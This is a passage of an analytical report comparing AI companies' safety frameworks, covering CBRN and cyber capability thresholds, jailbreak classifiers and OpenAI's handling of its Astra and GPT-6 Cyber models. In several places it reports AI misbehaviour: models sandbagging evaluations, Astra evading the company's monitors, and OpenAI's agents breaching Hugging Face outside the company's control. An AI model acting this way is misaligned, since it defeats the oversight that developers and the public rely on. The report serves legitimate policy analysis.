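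The criterion is also somewhat circular, because whether good tests exist for a risk depends heavily on whether anyone has funded their development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes the tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A company that had never invested in tests for a risk could leave it off the list because no mature tests existed. Objecting to the removal of persuasion, thezvi argues that the whole point of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

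One argument against including a risk without a testable threshold is that its safeguards would never take effect, because nobody could tell whether a model had reached the threshold. A company could also list 20 such risks and look more careful than a rival that listed three and tested for them thoroughly.

OpenAI treats some risks that it can't yet measure as research categories. For these, it promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework. But OpenAI gives no deadline for this work, so a risk could remain a research category indefinitely.

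Another problem with the reply is that a company can act without proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI says in its compliance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. A company could apply the same rule to a risk with no good tests, and assume that a model is dangerous until it has evidence to the contrary. This would be expensive, because with poor tests almost any capable model might need the safeguards.

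Anthropic takes a less demanding approach to misaligned AI systems. Its threshold describes systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. No single test score can show whether a system fits that description, but Anthropic still commits to publishing an assessment of the risk. When the tests for a risk are poor, a company therefore has a good reason to make a different kind of commitment, but not a strong reason to leave the risk out of its framework.

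Some easily calculated measures are poor guides to danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations.

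OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity might still help to show how fast AI is advancing overall, but it would not meet OpenAI's standard for a tracked risk, because it is a poor guide to whether a model could help with a particular attack.

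Even a good test can stop working if a model deliberately underperforms when it detects an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to find test methods that overcome this or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. If sandbagging became common, it would weaken the evidence on every tracked category.

### How the frameworks score against other industries

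In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which compares 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

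Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 51%, which means that much of the shortfall was in practices at least one competitor had already promised. In risk identification, the area closest to the choice of risks, the median was 16%, and adopting the best practices would have scored 47%.

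These percentages depend heavily on the criteria, which the researchers took from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues. Siméon Campos also co-wrote the study. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, that they checked whether commitments were present but not their quality, and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its 34% does not describe the current version.

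Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and set out no process for identifying others. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers do look for unlisted risks, by studying how people use their models and by consulting experts in other fields. This is consistent with the low scores, because a company may do this work without promising it in its framework. It could then stop without breaking a commitment.

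Every company also scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept in terms of both the likelihood and severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable conditions. OpenAI defines a severe harm as one that affects thousands of people, but doesn't say whether it would accept a one in 100 or a one in a million chance of causing it.

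Companies have some reason to avoid such numbers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often calculate risk from records of past component failures, while AI developers have no comparable history and rely mostly on expert opinion. Any figure a company published today would therefore be partly a guess. The Forum also argues that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, because that requires public debate. Even so, a rough figure would let outsiders see when a company had begun to accept more risk, and it would give the public something definite to debate.

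## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

AI companies agree more about biological and chemical weapons than about any other risk. Seven of the nine companies set a threshold for them, and every signatory of the EU Code must assess CBRN risks.

Developers prioritise these weapons partly because treaties already ban them, so a company that refuses to help people make them is not taking sides in a political dispute, as it might be if it restricted persuasion. The weapons also fit the criteria that companies use to choose risks. Google adds that defences against some of them are hard to build, but it thinks automated defences against cyberattacks could limit the damage if someone stole a dangerous model.

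Companies may also think alike because they consult some of the same people. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company consulted specialists from Deloitte, a consultancy, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, when it studied how a model could help an attacker. Some of this consultation took place at a meeting that the Frontier Model Forum organised for a wider group of experts.

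Developers also seemed to give up little by making a firm promise on these weapons. No legitimate customer wants a biological weapon, and in 2025 Anthropic expected its filters to block harmless requests by mistake in only "a narrow range of traffic". The burden on biologists has since turned out to be considerable.

### Whose ability, what baseline and which weapons

The table below compares the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026, version 3.1 of Google's framework and xAI's framework as it stood in late 2025. Anthropic calls the abilities described in its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework.

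| Threshold | Whose ability the model raises | Baseline | Known or new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | None stated | Known |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | New |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | Known |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | None stated | New for experts, either if the model works alone |
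| Google, tracked level | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Not specified |
| Google, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Not specified |
| xAI, limit on answers | Not specified | None | Not specified |

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about novices making known weapons and about more skilled people making new ones. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without a model's help, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place from the design of a weapon to its use.

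OpenAI places a model in Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model also reaches Tier 3 if it can produce a biological threat, new or existing, without human help once connected to laboratory tools.

Neither OpenAI nor Google has a threshold specifically for a model that helps a trained scientist make a known weapon. OpenAI puts a model that gives experts minor help, or lowers barriers for them, in Tier 1, its lowest tier, probably because experts need less help to begin with. Google classifies attackers by their resources rather than their training, so its thresholds could cover a skilled biologist working alone on a small budget.

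This gap could matter in practice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is the company's own account, and it does not establish that the scientists wanted a weapon. But it suggests that Anthropic also worries about people with far more than a basic background.

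OpenAI's baseline, the "tools of 2021", is nearly the same as Google's, a world without generative AI, because few people used generative AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is later, so it excludes any help that the models of 2023 already gave. This probably makes little difference for new weapons, because those models were unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist.

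However, Google's baseline can shift when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a release, because it may take into account what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. A Google model could therefore cross the threshold when compared with a world without AI, but be released with lighter safeguards because competitors' models already pose similar risks. That could allow the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

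Google also separates its tracked and critical levels by the size of the harm instead of the novelty of the weapon.

### What "CBRN" covers in practice

The CBRN label covers four kinds of weapon, but companies direct most of their work at biological ones. Under the CBRN heading of its compliance framework, OpenAI says it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. Tier 2 covers only those two, and the examples in Tier 3 are biological. A model unusually capable at nuclear engineering might not clearly reach either tier.

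OpenAI argues for treating nuclear weapons differently because much of the necessary information is classified and because there are physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. The classification also means that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A company could ask a government to run the tests. OpenAI plans to consult national security officials, which might lead to this, but it has set no date.

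OpenAI's argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which it discusses together with nuclear ones. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, needs no fissile material. OpenAI could reasonably leave such weapons out because they would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic, but it does not make that argument about severity here.

Anthropic's thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. They still covered all CBRN weapons in May 2025, when the company introduced classifiers as its main safeguard, but the classifiers at first dealt "exclusively" with biological weapons. Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats.

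Google and xAI kept the broad heading. Google bases its thresholds on "reference scenarios" but does not specify in the thresholds which weapons those scenarios involve, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much attention each kind of weapon gets.

### The first safeguards, in 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It added them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same period, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

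The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would mostly help attackers with long projects, over many conversations, and that such projects often fail at one or more difficult steps. Anthropic therefore concentrated its protections on "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat the safeguards on any question, because an attacker could use one throughout a project. It did not try to block every isolated fact that anyone could look up.

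To build the classifiers, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, clearly permitted and borderline uses. It used these descriptions to generate artificial conversations, and trained separate language models on them to tell harmful exchanges from acceptable ones. The classifiers can stop an answer while Claude is producing it.

Anthropic assumed that some jailbreaks would still get through. It pays outsiders to report them, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and runs slower checks on past conversations. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. In pre-release tests, outsiders found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it fixed.

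ASL-3 also includes protection against theft of the model's weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. That same month, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 must prevent. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is plausible for novices, who are unlikely to have accomplices inside an AI company. But Anthropic changed the standard just before applying it for the first time, which shows how much control a company keeps over even its firmest commitments.

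OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as having High biological and chemical capabilities and activated the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's compliance framework now describes this cautious practice.

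Anthropic's commitment has since become firmer in one respect. In 2025 the company said it might switch off the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. It now promises to keep them for any model that crosses the known-weapons threshold, whatever its competitors do. It made this promise after running its classifiers for many months, and at the same time made other promises conditional on what its rivals do. This fits the view that companies commit most readily to what they already do.

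### Did the models of 2025 help novices?

Few researchers have tested directly whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues did so in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks, giving one group access to mid-2025 AI models and the other only the internet. On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

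If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, though those differences could also be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

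The models in the trial date from about the same time as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have added their safeguards before they needed them. But neither company could have known the trial's result, and Anthropic had said it wanted to start early to improve its protections before they became essential.

The trial cannot show whether the models of 2026 help novices, because they are much more capable than those it tested. It also does not apply to CB-2 or Tier 3, because a beginner's difficulties in the lab are very different from those of a funded team that lacks one rare specialist.

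### Anthropic's findings in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly concluded that its best models had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. When it reached this conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, it called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September.

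CB-2 concerns well-funded teams, but a model meets it only if it can replace the specialist. The June finding is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement, made just before it, that the model could help such teams significantly. A model could make a funded team faster and more likely to succeed without crossing any threshold for new weapons.

Anthropic has also changed what it measures. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons. The current threshold concerns a team without a top specialist, and Anthropic last revised it on May 26, 2026, shortly before the finding on Mythos 5. The company says the revision made it "better track the threat model of concern". That may be true, and there is no sign in the company's explanation that it was trying to keep Mythos 5 below the line. But because the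 decision was close and the revision came so soon before it, outsiders have good reason to ask whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

Some of the evidence on the latest model, Mythos 5.2, comes from exercises in which teams of experts used it for difficult research. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from Anthropic's report on the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In each of two exercises, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without its help. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

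These results support Anthropic's conclusion, because a model with poor judgment about which ideas are new or workable is not yet a substitute for a top specialist. thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed it. Each release saves experts more time, and without a stated limit it is hard to say when the model goes from helping experts to replacing them.

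MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before the release of Mythos 5. Exercises with experts are probably more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow and expensive and involve few people. If models keep improving every few months, Anthropic may have to decide on each one with little new evidence.

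If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. Its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone, go much further. They include protecting model weights at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

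### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic already restricts the use of its models for biology more than the CB-1 threshold seems to require. It offers its most capable model in two versions, Mythos for vetted organisations and Fable for everyone else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, and that Fable's stronger safeguards make its wider release possible.

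Those safeguards block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable blocks such a request, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. Opus 5 itself has CB-1 capabilities, so the switch probably guards mainly against the more advanced help that Fable could give. If so, Anthropic has begun to apply some CB-2 protections without declaring that a model has reached CB-2.

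Most people who ask about biology have no interest in weapons, and Anthropic has gradually loosened its biology filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce mistaken refusals. It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for an attack. In November, early testing showed about 40% fewer biology blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

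Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers became more accurate, or that Anthropic accepted more risk to make customers happier. The company says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. Outsiders cannot check this from the number of blocks without also knowing how many dangerous requests got through.

### xAI's limit

xAI has set a number for that kind of failure. Its framework aims for its system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Unlike the other companies' thresholds, this limit measures how well the safeguards work and not what the model can do without them. A very dangerous model could meet it and a harmless one could fail it.

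The protection a 5% failure rate gives depends on how the failures occur. If the system answered 5% of restricted queries at random, someone who asked for one piece of information in 14 different ways would have about an even chance of getting it. Someone who needed ten separate answers and asked for each only once would have almost no chance of getting them all.

Real failures are not random, though. A universal jailbreak might get a model to answer nearly every prohibited question, and xAI could still record a failure rate below 5% if its test queries did not include that jailbreak. This is why Anthropic pays people to search for universal jailbreaks, although it has not set its own maximum failure rate.

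A numerical limit has the advantage that a company either meets it or does not, which is rarely true of limits defined by words like "significant" or "meaningful". But the result depends on the test questions. If most were crude requests that any filter would catch, xAI could easily meet its limit but learn little about how its system would respond to a patient and skilled attacker.

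## Cyberattacks

Security engineers often need to break into systems, with the owner's permission, because a working attack is the surest proof that a flaw is dangerous. A developer that stopped its model from helping with any attack would therefore also stop it from helping with much of the defence. Despite this difficulty, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all set thresholds for cyber capabilities, while Anthropic has set none.

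A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches one of them, High, if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. At this level, OpenAI is mainly concerned that attacks people already carry out would become more common.

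A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

A model can reach OpenAI's High or Critical level by finding flaws or by running whole attacks. Critical requires better-defended targets, more independence and more novelty, but the boundary between the levels is unclear. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said that High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds close to Critical.

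Google has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Because the threshold is defined by harm, it could cover a danger that nobody at Google has thought of yet, but outsiders cannot tell which abilities would put a model over the threshold. Google also tracks lower levels for CBRN weapons and loss of control, but not for cyberattacks.

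As of December 2025, Meta's framework described three outcomes: a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, automated discovery and use of critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular software before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from scams. As with the other risks in the framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" such an outcome.

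| Threshold | Scaling known attacks | Finding new flaws | Running a whole attack unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Central concern | Counts if the flaws matter in practice | Counts against reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not enough | Counts across many well-protected critical systems | Counts if the strategy is new and the target well protected |
| Google | Counts if the harm is severe | Counts if the harm is severe | Counts if the harm is severe |
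| Meta | Counts for scams | Counts for critical flaws in popular software | Counts against a well-protected corporate network |

OpenAI and Google also differ on safeguards for internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model at the High level for cyber capability on a large scale internally, but does not require them at the High level for biology. It reasons that a model skilled at hacking might get around the company's own monitoring and so weaken its control of every other risk. Google requires deployment safeguards at its cyber threshold only for external release, although its separate threshold for loss of control could lead it to add some internally.

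### The first High launch

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. To reach that decision, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It then chose one test for each skill.

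All three tests were easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for example, had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. OpenAI therefore treated passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model warranted that rating.

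GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the test of consistency, only slightly higher than the 87% scored by GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for a High cybersecurity rating. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this.

OpenAI released the model despite its High rating. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials. Automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, and OpenAI expected this to affect very few requests. These steps fit the framework, and they show that a company can cross a threshold with little harm to its business if it has prepared the safeguards in advance.

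### Astra and the Critical level

The Critical level was a harder test of the framework, because OpenAI had never specified which safeguards would be enough for it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on its own.

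By then OpenAI was already dealing with its own agents' breach of Hugging Face in July, which prompted it to rewrite the framework. OpenAI says that immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could safely resume. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first.

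OpenAI declared Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later. The table compares the main steps of 2026 with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with High safeguards, as a precaution | Safeguards before the release of a High model |
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | No pause below Critical |
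| August 7 | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules, and let other Astra work continue | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical |
| Until August 28 | Held back its largest planned training run | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
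| September 3 | Released Astra, with its advanced cyber abilities restricted | Release once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| November 5 | Released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to selected customers | The same, with vetted access as one possible safeguard |

OpenAI never announced a complete halt to Astra's development. Whether it should have depends on what it means to "specify" safeguards. If the August security rules count as the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified that standard before it rated Astra Critical, and work that met the rules could continue. This reading is reasonable because the framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard first. But under this reading, OpenAI could satisfy its strictest commitment by writing new rules when it needed them, and outsiders could not have known beforehand how much work would stop.

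In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while version 2 was still in force. OpenAI had not promised the update, so this was not a breach. However, the update would have let outsiders judge Astra's safeguards against a standard that OpenAI had set before it had a product waiting for release.

The threshold was also not the main cause of every pause. OpenAI links the two-week stop to the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part, and says it used the time to secure its training systems. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models again in late September, after further incidents with its agents, and resumed in October. The possible Critical rating led to narrower measures, such as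 stopping non-compliant Astra work and monitoring all of Astra's tool use. These measures still matter because OpenAI took them before Astra had caused any known harm.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI based the Critical rating on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

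To avoid this problem, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 vulnerabilities that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two zero-days that nobody had pointed out to it. In the expert assessments, it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that were both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. These results are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

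The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. The company may have seen more than it published, or chosen the stricter rating in a close case. Either way, it gave its most important new product a label that brought extra cost and bad publicity, which is some evidence that it applied the threshold in good faith.

The tests quickly stop being informative as models improve. By September, OpenAI had retired two kinds of test it had used to assess High capability because its models now scored too well on them. A company has to keep rebuilding the tests it uses to apply a threshold, even if the threshold's wording stays the same for years.

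### What OpenAI released anyway

The public version of Astra could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals.

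In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model's training does not stop every such request, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and treats accounts it considers risky more strictly. OpenAI selected the test prompts, and the results do not show how often a determined attacker would get past all the safeguards together.

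One weakness was in the monitoring that OpenAI had added. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI still released Astra, partly because it was less likely than Sol to break security rules. The framework allows this because OpenAI's leadership decides whether safeguards are sufficient after hearing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

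Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI had expected more disruption at launch than it wanted in the long run, so it accepted a worse product for a time. But it released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained for the abilities that made Astra dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds vulnerabilities and confirms they are exploitable, while staying within the scope researchers set. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, the model scored 48.5%, compared with 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. A Critical rating therefore affected who could use these abilities, but did not stop OpenAI from developing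 them further.

### Anthropic without a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers only the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises most, so the absence of a serious risk from the policy doesn't mean Anthropic ignores it. This limited scope does not explain why Anthropic ranks cyberattacks below the listed risks, even though OpenAI believes that a model it rates Critical for cybersecurity could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe.

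Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a capability the company would investigate, but set no formal threshold for it. Version 3.4 covers cyberattacks only indirectly, through its threshold for automated research.

Anthropic deals with most cyber risk outside its voluntary safety policy. Its usage policy forbids customers from breaking into computer systems without permission, but allows security testing that the owner has agreed to. Its compliance framework for California's Senate Bill 53 covers cyber offence because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law makes that framework binding, so its cyber commitments may be easier to enforce than the promises in the voluntary policy.

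The company has also restricted access to its best models. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, largely because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic said then that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. Its later split between Mythos and Fable continued that approach.

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement with Astra and Daybreak. If anything, Anthropic was more cautious in April, because it kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether, while OpenAI released a restricted Astra two days after rating it Critical. Anthropic's lack of a threshold did not make its handling of Mythos visibly less strict. The comparison is rough, though, because the models were different and a company may have commercial reasons to limit the supply of an expensive model.

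The missing threshold matters more for the future, because nothing in Anthropic's safety framework commits the company to hold back the next model with similar abilities, or to announce that a model has reached a dangerous level of hacking skill. With OpenAI, outsiders could point to a definition in its framework, the response it required and an expectation the company had missed. Anthropic's critics can point only to the company's decisions, which it could reverse without amending its framework.

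The Mythos case also complicates the claim that companies can make firm commitments only on the risks their frameworks prioritise. Anthropic evidently took cyberattacks seriously enough to give up sales. A framework's list of priority risks therefore doesn't show everything a company cares about, and Anthropic might be less resistant than its list suggests to a code restricting models with strong hacking abilities.

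### The same skill on both sides

GPT-6 Cyber's results show why companies do not simply withhold such models. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet.

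Criminals with the same model could have found the same vulnerabilities and kept them secret. The price would not have deterred many of them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per vulnerability.

Finding a software flaw protects users only once maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. Accounts differ on how much had been patched by early November. The Vanguard USA cites a report that the software's owners had patched everything, while NDTV says that Mozilla had only begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had reported 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches. If everyone gets a new model on the same day, attackers can use it before users have installed fixes. OpenAI therefore wants to equip trusted defenders before attackers can use AI on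 a large scale.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to give cyber defenders a head start. Its Blue tier offers general models for work such as finding flaws and responding to incidents, and its Red tier offers specialised models for authorised attacks. OpenAI says that Blue has safeguards suited to defensive work, while Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the model's system-level cyber guardrails.

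Vetting is necessary because a filter often cannot distinguish an attack from a security test. An engineer checking a hospital's network and a criminal preparing to extort the hospital may send the model the same request. A company can block a dangerous topic in biological weapons and make exceptions for a few laboratories, but exceptions for cyberattacks have to cover the whole security profession. The company therefore has to judge who is asking as well as what they ask.

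That judgment excludes some people with good reasons for access. Axios reports that frontier models often refuse requests from many defenders. The Vanguard USA reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The complaint is weaker if open models lag far behind, because restrictions then still keep the best tools from most criminals. If the gap is small, the restrictions mainly slow down people who obey the rules, and volunteers who maintain important software may find it hardest to get through the vetting.

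Under its competitor clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival. Google also considers rivals' public models, but without those conditions. Companies are likely to face more pressure to use such provisions for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because they can argue that defenders need the stronger model to keep up.

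A capability threshold cannot settle that argument, because it describes what a model can do, while the harm depends on whether attackers or defenders use the model first and how quickly people install fixes. OpenAI's Critical level itself depends on the state of the defences, since it concerns "hardened" systems. If defenders used GPT-6 Cyber to repair most of the flaws it can find, the model might no longer meet the definition a few years later. A weaker model could do more damage than Astra has if defenders were slow to repair flaws.

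## Automated AI research and loss of control

Developers often discuss the risk that AI will greatly speed up the development of better AI alongside the risk that people will lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system, but either can happen without the other. In autumn 2026, AI was helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but human researchers still controlled the work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they acted outside the company's control, but automated AI research played no part.

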